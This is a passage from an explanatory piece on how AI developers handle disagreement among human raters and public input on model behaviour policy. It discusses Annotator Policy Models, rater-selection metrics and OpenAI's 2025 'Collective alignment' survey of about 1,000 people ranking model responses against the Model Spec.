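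The developer first has to determine whether a rater misread the task or disagrees with the policy. It can use Annotator Policy Models to find possible cases of either, then clarify the instruction and ask the rater again. A rater who misread the task should then change the verdict. If the rater understands the policy but still considers the reply harmful, the developer has learned something about the policy that more training would hide.

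Mishra and colleagues warn against using their metrics to exclude groups whose scores fit the reference poorly. They recommend choosing the most responsive raters within every group and examining the items on which a group differs. This keeps every group in the pool, but a rater whose view is unusual within their group could still be excluded.

Keeping every rating, instead of one verdict per item, also preserves disagreement. If 30% of raters flag an item, the developer can check whether those raters are scattered across the pool or belong mostly to one group. But the model still has to respond to the request, and the ratings don't determine how much weight the objection should get.

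### Asking the public about the policy

A developer can also ask people outside the company to help decide the policy. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts chosen because the best behavior was debatable. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

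OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It reasoned partly that participants judged one conversation at a time, so their preferences couldn't reflect risks such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason not to follow a survey automatically, but it also leaves the final decision with the company.

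The 80% figure doesn't measure lean, because it doesn't show whether people wanted more refusals or fewer. It also depends on how the model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. OpenAI chose the prompts, and all participants had to read English. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, so gold labels based on the revised policy would still depend partly on the company's reading of their views.
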